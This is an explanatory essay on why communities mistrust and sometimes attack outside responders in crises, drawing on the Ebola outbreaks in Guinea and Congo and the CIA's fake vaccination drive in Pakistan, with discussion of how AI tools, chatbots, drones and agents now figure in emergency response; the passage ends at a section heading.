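# Mistrust of outside responders in crises and its lessons for AI in emergency response

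## What does mistrust of responders look like, and where does AI now enter emergencies?

In epidemics, wars and natural disasters, people sometimes avoid, turn away or attack the outsiders who come to help them. Anthropologists, doctors and aid agencies study this mistrust because it leads to deaths on both sides, as sick people stay away from treatment and relief workers get hurt. AI systems now do part of emergency response work, from spotting outbreaks to answering the public's questions, and they are used in places where people already have reasons, good and bad, to doubt outsiders.

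In July 2014 eight youths, some with slingshots and machetes, blocked the path into Kolo Bengou, a village in the forest region of Guinea, to keep health workers out. Ebola had probably reached the village. Adam Nossiter reported their reasons in a New York Times article that opens *The New York Times Staff*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of the newspaper's prize-winning coverage. Their 17-year-old leader, Faya Iroundouno, said of Doctors Without Borders, the main medical charity fighting the disease there, "Wherever those people have passed, the communities have been hit by illness."

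That was a fair observation, but villagers who concluded that the doctors were spreading the virus were wrong, because the teams went where people were already ill. Other fears in the region were better founded. A villager who thought of the charity's treatment centre in Guéckédou as a place where people mostly died was close to the truth. A nurse there told Nossiter that people who came in did not leave alive, and more than 80 per cent of those infected in the region had died.

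A responder is any person, organisation or machine that comes from outside a community to act in its emergency. Responders can be outsiders even in their own country. A nurse from the capital can be as much a stranger in a village as a nurse from Belgium. According to Save the Children (2026), national staff were the victims in 98 per cent of attacks on aid workers so far in 2026. Wilkinson and Fairhead (2016) explain in *Comparison of social resistance to Ebola response in Sierra Leone and Guinea* that even the local prefect in Guinea was usually an outsider, because the state had long posted civil servants away from their home regions.

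Acceptance is the consent of local people and armed groups to a responder's presence. Many aid agencies rely on it for their safety, and Kolo Bengou had withdrawn it. Legible intention is a purpose that the people affected can correctly infer from what a responder says, shows and does. A responder with bad purposes can also be legible, and people who refuse that responder are showing good judgement. The Ebola teams had little legible intention. They wore suits and masks that covered them from head to toe, and burned much of the outfit after helping a patient. This is ordinary caution to anyone who knows infection control, but it looks very different to someone who has never seen it.

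People who refuse a responder may be doubting quite different things. Four questions cover most of them, and all four came up in Guinea:

1. Is it competent? Families who saw few patients return from the treatment centre had grounds to doubt that it could save anyone, and no cure existed.
2. Does it mean well? The anthropologist James Fairhead (2016), in *Understanding Social Resistance to the Ebola Response in the Forest Region*, reports fears that treatment centres stole blood and body parts, and that ambulances came to infect people on purpose.
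3. Whom does it serve? Members of the ruling political elite joined the missions that taught villagers about Ebola, and their public meetings looked like electioneering.
4. Can anyone hold it to account? When the regional governor came to Womey in September 2014, residents wanted to raise wider grievances. The delegation would speak only of Ebola.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Better training for nurses, for example, won't reassure a villager who thinks the clinic belongs to a hostile party. Wilkinson and Fairhead give the third question the most weight. Guinea and neighbouring Sierra Leone have similar burial customs, poor health services and histories of slavery and extraction. Yet by the end of 2014, Sierra Leoneans had mostly moved from riots and stone-throwing to apparent acceptance, while defiant resistance persisted in Guinea. Wilkinson and Fairhead offer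 a political explanation. The response worked through state structures in both countries, but those structures connected very differently with the institutions people trusted. The study compares only two countries, and its evidence is largely press and technical reports and the researchers' own involvement in the response. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame "culture" alone, as much of the early commentary did.

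### Five forms of mistrust

Avoidance is the mildest form of mistrust and the hardest to interpret. Villagers in Guinea fled at the sight of a Red Cross truck. Families hid the sick and buried the dead without protection. But Wilkinson and Fairhead warn against inferring resistance from non-compliance. A patient may stay at home because no safe transport exists, because nobody else can mind the children, or because the household could not survive a quarantine. Guinean authorities adopted the word "reticence" to distinguish reluctance from opposition. The distinction matters because an agency that assumes every missing patient is hostile will try to persuade patients who need transport.

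Some people refuse openly by declining treatment, turning their backs on a speaker, or withholding the names of those who have been near a patient. *Historical Parallels, Ebola Virus Disease and Cholera* lists the withholding of names among the effects of distrust in West Africa. Responders dislike refusal, but they learn more from it than from avoidance because people who refuse often say why.

Rumour ranks above refusal because it spreads. One household's refusal keeps a team out of one house, while a story that ambulances carry the infection gives every household on the road a reason to refuse. CDAC Network's *The infrastructure of trust*, an essay from an organisation that works on communication with people in crises, attributes some rumours to fear, missing official information or an honest effort to make sense of danger. Armed actors, political groups and scammers plant others deliberately.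 The two kinds can look identical from a distance, but a correction that suits a frightened parent will do little against an organised campaign.

Obstruction stops responders from reaching anyone, including neighbours who might want help. In June and July 2014, people in 26 villages in Guéckédou prefecture cut bridges, felled trees across roads and stoned vehicles that came in. Residents accused conciliatory neighbours of treason and beat people who assisted aid organisations, according to the anthropologist Julienne Anoko, whom Fairhead cites. Doctors Without Borders classed 12 villages as "red", meaning that they might harbour Ebola but its teams could not safely enter. Some of this resistance was reasonable. Other researchers whom Fairhead discusses point out that villagers sealed themselves off for the same reason that health officials impose quarantines. In one village, young people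 moved to farm camps because they worried that either their elders or the aid teams would bring the virus.

The last form of mistrust is attack. In early April 2014, a crowd of urban youths attacked the first Ebola treatment centre in Macenta, about a week after it was set up. Over the last six months of that year, Red Cross volunteers in Guinea reported an average of ten attacks a month, from verbal abuse to physical assault. In September, residents of Womey killed eight members of the visiting delegation, which included doctors, politicians and journalists.

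These forms need not occur in order, and they rarely apply to a whole population. Fairhead stresses that cooperation was also widespread in Guinea, and *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* (Claude, Underschultz and Hawkes, 2019) found a similar mixture in eastern Congo.

### What the casualty figures count

The best-known statistics on violence against responders come from the Aid Worker Security Database, which the research group Humanitarian Outcomes started in 2005. The group's *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) lists 350 aid workers killed, 322 wounded and 235 kidnapped in 2025, a total of 907. States or de facto authorities detained or arrested another 280. Only 2024 had more deaths. The group's *Aid Worker Security Report* (2025) put that year's toll at 383, since revised to 387, and the group often revises its figures when new information comes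 in. This year looks less deadly so far, with 82 aid workers killed, 97 injured and 39 kidnapped by 19 August, according to a United Nations statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026).

Most of the killing comes from wars and has little to do with what communities think of aid workers, so these numbers don't measure how far communities have turned against aid. Gaza, with 186 deaths, and Sudan, with 71, account for 73 per cent of the aid workers killed in 2025. Aerial bombardment caused 68 per cent of the Gaza deaths, or about 126, which is more than a third of all aid worker deaths worldwide. In Sudan, most died from small-arms fire in an intense conflict. States were again the most frequent known perpetrators, although attacks by non-state armed groups and criminals also rose.

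The exact share of attacks that comes from angry or frightened civilians is unknown. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Database (AWSD) Codebook* (2026) states that the attacker is unconfirmed in most recorded attacks. When the attacker is known, the coders have a category for aid recipients with a grievance, but they group civilian mobs with lone attackers and common criminals under "unaffiliated". They also leave out government health workers unless an aid agency supports the facility or programme, and in many epidemics government staff do much of the work that people resist.

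The database also excludes incidents below a threshold of harm. Someone must die, be raped or sexually assaulted, need medical treatment for a wound, or be held by kidnappers or the authorities for more than 24 hours. It therefore omits a tree felled across the road to a village with Ebola and a family hiding a sick child, though either may lead to more deaths than a beating. The database serves its intended purpose well, but evidence on the first four forms of mistrust, and much of the fifth, has to come from surveys, interviews and case studies.

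In one line of its 2026 report, Humanitarian Outcomes links growing "criminalisation, control, and distrust of aid" in some insecure countries to shrinking access, and considers these trends a threat to the acceptance that agencies spent decades building. It refers mainly to distrust by governments and other authorities. About a third of the aid workers detained in 2025 were held in Yemen.

### Four ways AI enters an emergency

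AI can assist human staff in the background, speak to the public, operate at the scene as a machine, or act by itself. These differences matter for trust because they determine what a person in the emergency encounters.

The most established use of AI in emergencies is as a tool for human staff. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for early signs of unusual illness. Villagers never see the system, only the response team that arrives sooner because of it. Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO's African region, says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that 44 of the region's 47 countries now use it, and that staff consult it daily in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo.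 Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence also includes telephone alerts, clinic reports and human checking, so automated scanning accounts for an unknown part of that gain.

Aid agencies can also use such tools to translate, summarise and sort what people tell them. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, report from their ongoing tests that language models handle plainly stated needs such as hunger or shelter reasonably well, but do less well where culture, fear or stigma shapes what people say. Few people tell an organisation directly that they suspect it, so a summary of their comments may well leave out the suspicion and include only practical requests, such as for blankets.

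AI acts as a voice when it communicates directly with the public. The most common current example is a chatbot or AI-powered search engine that someone consults on a phone. CDAC Network points out that an ordinary search offers several sources to compare, whereas these systems give one combined answer, and that a road that is safe in the morning may be unsafe by the afternoon. People already use these systems in emergencies without any aid agency having to deploy them, and may act on the answers before any official reaches them.

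People judge a machine at the scene of an emergency by what they can see and hear. The American company Zipline has delivered blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016 with small drones that fly their routes on autopilot. Whether or not the autopilot counts as AI, people below see an uncrewed aircraft and have to guess its purpose. That guess is fairly safe in Rwanda, but in Ukraine, where expanded drone warfare drove a marked rise in violence against aid workers in 2025, people would have serious difficulty telling that a relief drone had come to help.

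The newest form is the AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or filing reports, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Its clearest current use is in office work. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by two non-profit organisations in which 29.8 per cent of humanitarian workers said they were using agents. The previous year's survey had not recorded agents. The figure covers respondents' own work and does not show how many aid agencies use agents to deal with disaster survivors.

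The same survey is the best available guide to AI adoption. It drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries, and nearly half the responses came from sub-Saharan Africa. Of the respondents, 95.3 per cent had used AI for work and 75 per cent used it daily or weekly, mostly for writing, research, summaries and translation with commercial products such as ChatGPT. Fewer than 10 per cent used AI for tasks like forecasting or satellite imagery. Respondents volunteered, and people who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so 95.3 per cent is likely too high for the sector as a whole.

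The gap between individuals' and employers' use of AI is more informative, because it appears within the same group of respondents. Only 9 per cent said that their organisation had integrated AI widely, and 23.3 per cent that it had a formal AI policy. Much of the AI in emergency response has arrived on staff members' own phones and laptops, often with no written rule about what it may do or who is responsible for its mistakes. Local organisations, whose staff are often the best known to the people they serve, had the highest rate of daily use, but 13 per cent of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 39 per cent in United Nations agencies.

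## Why did communities in Congo resist the Ebola responses?

Detecting an outbreak early only helps if people then let the response team in, and many in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo have not. The region has had the second- and third-largest Ebola outbreaks on record. One lasted from 2018 to 2020, mostly in North Kivu province. The government declared the other on 15 May 2026, and it is still spreading. In both, families fought burial teams over the bodies of their relatives, and crowds attacked treatment centres.

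SSHAP (2026), a network of social scientists who advise on humanitarian emergencies, tells responders to stop using the word "resistance" and to look at what helps people protect themselves and what hinders them. Here, "resistance" means open refusal, obstruction and attack, but not avoidance.

### North Kivu, 2018 to 2020

By June 2020 this outbreak had reached 3,470 probable or confirmed cases and killed 2,287 people (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021, *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola*). Responders isolated and treated the sick, monitored for 21 days anyone who had been near them, vaccinated those contacts and the contacts' own contacts, and buried the dead with infection controls. All of this depended on families being willing to name their contacts to strangers and let them take the sick and the dead.

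Armed groups had massacred civilians in North Kivu for years before Ebola came. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* (Oppenheim, Lidow and colleagues, 2019) counts parts of the national army among the perpetrators. From 2014 onwards, attackers killed hundreds of people around the city of Beni, and residents saw little outside help. But when a virus appeared that could spread abroad, foreign doctors, vehicles and money arrived within weeks. Residents could fairly ask why deaths from Ebola mattered so much more than the others. Some told Red Cross volunteers, who recorded what they heard during home visits, that response teams had come to kill the Nande, the main ethnic group around Beni and nearby Butembo. The claim was false, but it came from a population that soldiers had failed to protect and had sometimes attacked.

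The government deepened suspicion in December 2018 when it excluded several areas of North Kivu, long an opposition stronghold, from the national elections and gave Ebola as the reason. A new president took office the next month without their votes. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Community first* describes how people came to see Ebola as a political tool for keeping them from the polls. The decision did keep them from voting, though it is harder to say whether the government intended that. Some went on to believe that officials had invented the disease to postpone the election. This belief was false, and it was dangerous because it gave people a reason to ignore the virus.

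People also resented the money. The response brought vehicles, hotel rooms and good salaries for one disease to a region short of ordinary health care, and people called it "Ebola business". Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2026) reports that armed groups took advantage of the funds. It also cites the Congo Research Group, an independent organisation, which concluded in 2021 that parties to the conflict had exploited the outbreak for material gain and so had an incentive to obstruct the response. Residents were therefore right that people were profiting from Ebola. This evidence does not show that responders deliberately kept the disease going, as some residents claimed, but there was a real conflict of interest, since a driver with a well-paid Ebola job, for example, would lose it when the outbreak ended.

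Armed escorts then visibly tied the health teams to the state. Oppenheim and colleagues report, citing WHO's own statements, that armed officers regularly went with health workers into high-risk areas, particularly when the teams were searching for people who might have caught the virus. The danger was real, as security reviews identified 140 armed groups in the area, and for much of the outbreak WHO-led operations had to work from a base hundreds of miles from the patients. But when a nurse arrives with armed men, a household has to guess whether it can still refuse. People asked the Red Cross volunteers why armed men were guarding the hospitals.

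Human Rights Watch concludes that security personnel hindered the health work in this outbreak and deepened mistrust. That is plausible, but its 2026 research on the Ebola responses rests on interviews with nine aid workers and public health experts. Such interviews can't easily separate the effects of security escorts from those of the violence that made agencies want them. The Red Cross went without armed guards. "Community acceptance, that's our security," one of its representatives told PBS News. The representative also said that militarised burials in West Africa had led some residents to hide deaths.

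Responders also took away the sick and the dead, which is how most families met them. Volunteers recorded 7,694 comments that expressed mistrust of the treatment centres, including the claim that a person could arrive in good health and die within minutes. About two thirds of those infected died, so many families did see a relative walk in and never come out. Burials could be just as harsh. Medical Xpress (2019) describes one in Butembo where gloved workers buried the coffin in silence, without a religious ceremony, while half a dozen police officers stood guard and the family watched from a distance. One relative could place a cross on the grave after putting on gloves. That same week, crowds stoned two burial teams, one in Butembo and one in Bunia, the capital of neighbouring Ituri province.

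The burial rules applied even to people who hadn't died of Ebola. Global Press Journal's *‘Let Us Bury Our Dead’* describes the case of Esperance, a 14-year-old girl who died of malaria in the Ituri town of Komanda. The health ministry required trained teams to bury everyone who died in the area. That rule makes sense in an epidemic, since mourners could be infected if an Ebola death were mistaken for something else. A team in hooded coveralls wrapped Esperance's body in plastic and took it away, and her mother, Charlotte Masika, lost the chance to bury her.

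Some responders also abused the people they had come to help. In September 2021 an independent commission set up by WHO's director-general reported on sexual abuse and exploitation during the outbreak. It identified 83 alleged perpetrators and found that at least 21 had worked for WHO. Women said men had demanded sex in return for jobs on the response, and there were nine allegations of rape. Journalists first published women's accounts in September 2020, about three months after the outbreak ended, so public outrage over the scandal can't explain what crowds did in 2019. But the women themselves knew about the abuse at the time, and their families and neighbours probably did too. The findings give anyone deciding in 2026 whether to trust the same agencies a sound reason to ask who holds responders to account.

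### How widespread was the mistrust?

Two research teams surveyed North Kivu in the first weeks of the outbreak and got very different results. *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak* (Vinck, Pham and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 961 adults in Beni and Butembo. A little over a third (349) trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and about a quarter (230) thought the outbreak was not real. Oppenheim and colleagues surveyed people across the whole province by text message and found far more trust in health workers.

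| | Vinck and colleagues | Oppenheim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Beni and Butembo | All of North Kivu |
| Dates in 2018 | 1–16 September | 17 August–11 September |
| Method | Household survey | Text messages to a phone panel |
| Respondents | 961 | 658 |
| Had heard of the outbreak | 100% | 92% |
| Trusted health workers | 61.5% | 83% |
| Would accept an Ebola vaccine | 63.3% | 85% |

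Oppenheim and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, one of which is schooling. People have to read to answer a text message, and those who own phones tend to be richer and better educated. In the household survey, trust in health workers rose from 56 per cent among people who had not finished primary school to 67.1 per cent among those who had finished secondary school. But schooling explains only part of the gap. On those figures, even if everyone in a sample had finished secondary school, only about 67 per cent would trust health workers, compared with the 83 per cent found in the phone survey.

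Their other explanation, geography, fits less well. Beni and Butembo were at the centre of the outbreak, while the phone survey included places far from it. But Oppenheim and colleagues also note that people in the region's cities generally show more trust than people in the countryside, which should have raised the household figure. In the northern part of the province, where both cities lie, 89 per cent of their own respondents trusted health workers, more than in the province as a whole. Only 166 people answered from there, but the lower end of the margin of error is still 83 per cent.

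Other factors must explain much of the difference. People on the phone panel had already agreed to take part in surveys, so they may have been more trusting to begin with. Depending on each survey's wording, "health workers" could also mean the nurse at the local clinic or the team in protective suits. And someone in a war zone who gets a text from a stranger may think "yes" is the safe reply. Neither survey can show which of these factors matters most.

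The comparison within the household survey is more useful because it avoids all of these problems. Most respondents trusted health workers, but most did not trust local authorities to represent them. They seem to have doubted whose interests the response served more than they doubted the nurses' competence. Both surveys ended in mid-September 2018, before the government cancelled the vote and before most of the violence, so they can't show how far trust later fell.

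Red Cross volunteers collected 292,232 comments from August 2018 to February 2020 in places with recent cases. Earle-Richardson and colleagues sorted them by theme and found that a tenth concerned profit and politics. People said 12,771 times that Ebola was a business or that someone was profiting from it, and 6,574 times that it did not exist. But they also thanked the volunteers for raising awareness in 16,475 comments, asked for handwashing stations in 15,218, and asked for the vaccination programme to expand or change in 14,106. Many people wanted more of the response, and some suspected discrimination because teams vaccinated only contacts and not whole neighbourhoods. The comments aren't a representative sample. People made them to a local volunteer at the door, and teams had instructions to leave when a neighbourhood became tense, so the angriest residents are probably missing.

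### Who carried out the attacks?

WHO counted 420 attacks on health facilities in eastern Congo during the outbreak (cited in Earle-Richardson and colleagues). Anderson (2026) reports more than 450 incidents, with 25 health workers killed and 27 abducted, in *Attack on Ebola Hospital in Eastern Congo Echoes Past Violence*. The Humanitarian Practice Network gives a figure of about 390 attacks across the whole country in 2019 alone, with 11 health workers killed and 83 health workers and patients injured. These totals cover different periods and areas, so they don't necessarily contradict one another.

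According to the Humanitarian Practice Network, a third of the 2019 attacks were acts of resistance to the response. The rest presumably had other motives, and there are many other motives for violence in Congo. Human Rights Watch cites 325 reported attacks on health care there in 2025, when the country was between these two outbreaks, nearly three times as many as in 2024. In one of the massacres it documents, fighters of the Allied Democratic Forces, a group affiliated with the Islamic State, killed 17 people at a church-run health centre in Biambwe in November 2025, where they attacked the maternity ward. This massacre is not evidence that the community mistrusted health workers.

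A Reuters article in Polity (2026) distinguishes spontaneous outbursts of local anger in the 2018–2020 outbreak from attacks by militias seeking to exploit it for political and financial gain. It attributes many of the attacks to militias but gives no number. A crowd that wants a body back may go home if it gets a say in the burial, but better burials give a militia no reason to stop if it wants money or wants the government to look weak. The militia may even prefer that people keep distrusting the health teams.

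Crowds and militias are hard to separate, though, because several armed groups in the region claim to defend a particular community. *Faith, fear and trust* (Mishra and Silveiro, 2026) describes a village in the current outbreak where residents told a burial team that they would call armed rebels if it stayed. The threat worked because rebels were near enough to call. The team left and the family carried out the burial, possibly exposing dozens of people to Ebola.

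### The outbreak of 2026

By 2 December 2026 Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 deaths and 3,512 recoveries, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had reached 69 health zones in eight provinces and was still spreading in 44 of them, with over 90 per cent of recent cases in Ituri and North Kivu. Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports that this is the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, with 1.5 times as many cases as the West African outbreak at the same stage. Nigeria and Kenya have contained the cases that reached them.

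Response teams have recently been reaching 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, short of their 95 per cent target. The causes WHO lists include insecurity, scarce resources, poor transport and phone coverage, and community fear. Officials reported 40 new deaths on 1 December, 25 of them outside treatment centres (Herriman, 2026, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*). Some of those 25 people may have been afraid of the centres, and others may have had no safe way to reach one.

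Several of the old grievances were already present when the outbreak began. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a SciDev.Net article from June, reports that communities were angry at health workers over years of neglect of their other health crises. However, the flood of money that had contributed to resistance in the earlier outbreak had partly given way to cuts. US emergency aid to Congo fell from $805 million in 2024 to $373 million in 2025, and Grace Tran, who worked on Ebola preparedness for the US aid agency in 2018, told Human Rights Watch that the cuts had ended many community outreach programmes. "A lot of the trust that we built disappeared," she said.

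#### Why isolation looked pointless

The type of virus gave people another reason to doubt the treatment centres. The Bundibugyo virus has no vaccine or approved treatment. Responders in the earlier outbreak had a vaccine, but it was for a different Ebola virus, the Zaire strain. People who remember that vaccine may well ask why nobody is bringing it now. SSHAP advises responders to explain the difference between the two viruses, and warns that words such as "vaccine", "disinfect" and "decontaminate" don't translate easily into local languages.

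Staff can give isolated patients fluids, pain relief and treatment for other infections, and this care can save lives. But much of the benefit of isolation goes to people who avoid catching the virus, and families can't see the infections it prevents. Relatives see that the patient has gone behind a barrier, that about half of confirmed patients die, and that if their relative dies, they will lose the body as well. A family that considers only its own patient might reasonably keep that patient at home, even though the neighbours would then bear some of the risk.

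Some patients in treatment centres do survive. On 1 December, 23 recovered and 15 died. One day's figures can't show how much the centres improve a patient's chances, and neither can a comparison with deaths at home, because people who recover at home may never be counted. Centres also sometimes fail to feed their patients, and Human Rights Watch points out that relatives then have to bring food and risk infection themselves.

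#### Burials

Normally the family takes the body and handles it according to its customs, a resident told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). During the outbreak only health workers may touch it, because the bodies of people who die of Ebola still contain a lot of virus. WNYC's *Why are people attacking Ebola clinics?* cites a WHO estimate that funeral practices may have contributed to 60 per cent of cases in Guinea a decade ago. Authorities near the centre of the current outbreak have also limited funerals to 50 people.

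Within ten days of the declaration, crowds had attacked three facilities in Ituri, and at least two of the attacks were over the bodies of people who had died. On 21 May protesters in Rwampara, near Bunia, burned treatment tents after the authorities refused to release a man's body for a traditional burial. Daily Sabah's *Ebola tensions erupt in DRC as protesters torch treatment tents* identifies him as a popular local footballer. Soon afterwards residents of Mongbwalu burned a tent that Doctors Without Borders had helped to set up. Young men then stormed the town's hospital to demand the bodies of two relatives, and staff rushed to evacuate patients as gunfire sounded nearby, according to Xinhua's *In DR Congo's Ebola hotspot, each burial becomes test of trust* (2026).

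These crowds endangered patients, but they knew what they wanted. They demanded the bodies even though the staff had told them that a traditional burial was too risky.

In Mutumbi, 25 kilometres outside Bunia, a family refused to let a response team use a body bag and delayed a safe burial for more than 24 hours, according to WHO Africa's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026). Mourners there lie on the body of the dead person to express love and attachment. With a bag, relatives said, "it is as if the soul of the deceased were condemned." Explaining how Ebola spreads doesn't answer this objection, because someone can accept every fact about the virus and still believe that the bag harms the soul.

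The Red Cross had already changed its body bags by then. In June an official of its international federation told UN News (2026) that teams had begun using bags with a window after hearing from communities, so that relatives could see the face. In Ituri, teams place the bag in a coffin with transparent side panels (The Star, 2026). This addresses the fear that the bag contains someone else, or that someone has taken parts of the body. But relatives still can't lie on the body, so for a family like the one in Mutumbi the change solves only part of the problem.

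#### Escorts again

The state again sent armed men to protect the response. Police in Rwampara fired warning shots and tear gas at the crowd. Two days later, armed soldiers and police guarded a communal burial there while relatives stood crying at a distance, according to PBS News. The burial team understandably wanted protection, since people had set fire to the treatment tents two days earlier. But many residents had good reason to fear the security forces. Human Rights Watch interviewed a 17-year-old girl who said that four soldiers beat and raped her in April 2025 in Djugu, a territory in the same province. When fighters killed at least 70 people in the North Kivu village of Ntoyo that September, the army arrived after the massacre.

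The Red Cross's policy of going without guards has not kept its volunteers safe either. Health Policy Watch's *Violence Against Ebola Responders Mounts in DRC as Red Cross Condemns Attacks* reports 11 violent incidents against the organisation in the first 100 days, in which attackers injured 12 volunteers and burned an ambulance. Nobody knows how many attacks guards would have prevented or provoked.

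#### Attacks by crowds and by armed groups

AP's *Safety fears limit Ebola response in Congo* (2026) reports that authorities had recorded at least a dozen attacks on health facilities and workers by July. The violence has continued since. Most of the incidents reporters have described in detail involve residents or bereaved families. This may partly reflect where reporters can go, since it is easier to interview people outside a burned tent in a town than to establish who ambushed a vehicle on a rural road.

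Who controls a town does not reliably show who attacked responders there. In June, people attacked a burial team in Katana, a South Kivu town held by M23 rebels, and the team abandoned the coffin. Reuters' *Congo reports attack on Ebola burial team as cases rise* (2026) identifies the attackers as residents.

Doctors in Ituri lit a fire outside a treatment centre to protest that they hadn't received their pay, not because they mistrusted medicine. Many other frontline workers in the province went on strike for the same reason. The strikes probably did as much as any rumour to confirm to patients that they couldn't rely on the response.

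### Misinformation or experience?

Officials often blame misinformation for the resistance. AP's *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) reports that they name it, alongside attacks, as a reason the outbreak is so hard to stop. On this view, people resist because they believe false things about the disease, so responders should correct those beliefs. Nouvet and Halim (2026), in *No safe and effective Ebola response without trust*, object to early coverage that explained the May attacks by a lack of understanding and a need for education. Human Rights Watch likewise emphasises people's experience of conflict, abuse and neglect. If people resist because outsiders and officials have treated them badly, better information will do little until the treatment improves.

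False beliefs about Ebola certainly do harm. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a Radio Okapi report from November, describes funerals in the Mangala health zone of Ituri where people pour petrol over the bodies of Ebola victims because they have heard that it kills the virus. This belief clearly needs correcting, but it is an unusual form of resistance, because the mourners believe Ebola is real and are trying to disinfect the body, though by the wrong method. Petrol may appeal to them partly because it seems to let them run the funeral themselves.

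Ignorance was probably not the main cause, since education made only a modest difference to trust in the survey by Vinck and colleagues. A third of respondents who had finished secondary school did not say that they trusted health workers. An earlier study of several conflict areas, cited by Oppenheim and colleagues, found no consistent link between education and belief in rumours. Disbelief in Ebola doesn't explain all the reluctance either. About a quarter of Vinck's respondents thought that the outbreak was not real, but more than a third did not say they would accept a vaccine, so at least one in ten were reluctant without thinking that the outbreak was fake.

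Ignorance is an even weaker explanation for resistance to burial teams. *Why funerals can become flashpoints during Ebola outbreaks*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes West African families who prepared bodies themselves because they feared a team would take them and bury them without the customary rituals. Many of these families understood the danger. Charlotte Masika was right about what her daughter had died of, and the family in Mutumbi objected to what the body bag meant.

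The argument from experience explains these cases better, but it has weaknesses too. Almost everyone in eastern Congo has lived through conflict and neglect, yet most people there did not attack anybody, and majorities in both surveys trusted health workers. A shared history can't by itself explain why one family throws stones and the next accepts a burial team. The explanation needs a trigger, which in many of the cases reporters describe was the death of a relative. The argument is also too easy to make after the fact, since in a region with this much violence a researcher can find some past injury behind almost any belief.

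If experience shapes belief, people in the areas with the worst violence should be the most likely to suspect the army of spreading Ebola. Oppenheim and colleagues report that 5 per cent of people thought so in the southern part of North Kivu outside Goma, which had seen intense conflict, compared with 2 per cent in the province as a whole. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the margins of error overlap, and the belief was rare everywhere.

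Changes in responders' behaviour provide a better test of why people resisted. In 2019, teams in North Kivu began to let families choose where to bury their dead and to include the funeral rites of groups such as the Nande. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Grief and memorialisation* reports that comments about burials then improved. Earle-Richardson and colleagues also found that talk of stolen organs and bodies declined over time in all four health zones they examined. Other things changed in the same months, including how long people had known the teams, so this isn't proof. Still, it's hard to see why letting families choose a burial place would have helped if people's only problem had been a false idea about the virus.

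Misinformation and experience also reinforce each other. In June the Red Cross official told UN News that some communities feared chlorine as a poison, and that his teams "did not argue" but showed people how they prepared the disinfectant. A demonstration can correct that false belief, but people who have good reason to think officials want to harm them will see a stranger spraying a chemical around the house as evidence that they are right. Although its title emphasises rumours, Gavi's *In the DRC fighting Ebola means fighting rumours* gives a pastor a decisive role in one Bunia case, after a family had refused to let health teams take samples.

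On balance, experience explains more of the open refusal than misinformation does, and most of the suspicion about votes, money and soldiers. Misinformation explains particular dangerous practices, such as pouring petrol on the dead, and it probably makes some people refuse who otherwise wouldn't. How much each contributes to the attacks is still uncertain. Vinck and colleagues found that people with low trust in institutions, and people who believed false claims about Ebola, were less likely to take precautions. But they questioned each person only once, so we can't tell from their data whether distrust led people to believe the rumours or the other way round.

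## Why are vaccinators attacked?

The residents of North Kivu who said that Ebola teams had come to kill them were wrong. Pakistanis who suspect polio vaccinators of spying for the United States are also wrong, as far as anyone has shown, but the CIA did use a vaccination drive as cover in 2011.

Polio can paralyse a child for life, and the wild virus remains endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Vaccinators carry oral drops from door to door. Many are Lady Health Workers, government staff who each look after about 150 homes. The family may well know the vaccinator, but attackers still treat her as an agent of outsiders.

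### The search for Osama bin Laden

In the summer of 2010, the CIA received intelligence that bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted proof before sending troops into an allied country. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes the CIA's plan to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

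The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them or Pakistan's health authorities the purpose. In March 2011 the team began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor neighbourhood. The vaccine was real and, as far as anyone knows, safe. But a full course takes three doses, and after the first the team left for the rich suburb where the compound stood. Scientific American's 2013 editorial *How the CIA’s Fake Vaccination Campaign Endangers Us All* takes this as proof that the children's interests did not guide the effort.

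Accounts differ on what happened at the compound. According to National Geographic (2015), a woman at the gate refused to let the team vaccinate the children, and Afridi pressed her for the mobile number of the man of the house. The number belonged to bin Laden's messenger, whom the CIA had never located. *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden* (Schone, 2011) cites an American official who said Afridi did gain access. It is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA.

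American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011. On 11 July the Guardian revealed the vaccination drive, and the US defense secretary confirmed Afridi's role the following January. A Pakistani court sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

The Pakistani Taliban had opposed polio vaccination long before the Guardian's story. Maulana Fazlullah, who later led the movement, preached against it on illegal radio from 2006 and called it a plot to make Muslims infertile. Roul (2014), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that Fazlullah's faction was the first to describe the campaigns as Western espionage. The Guardian's story provided the first good evidence for the espionage accusation, and a Taliban edict of June 2012 named Afridi and warned that "polio agents could also be spies". The story did not support the infertility claim, but people who had just seen the Taliban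 proved right about espionage had some reason to listen to their other claims.

### Measuring the damage

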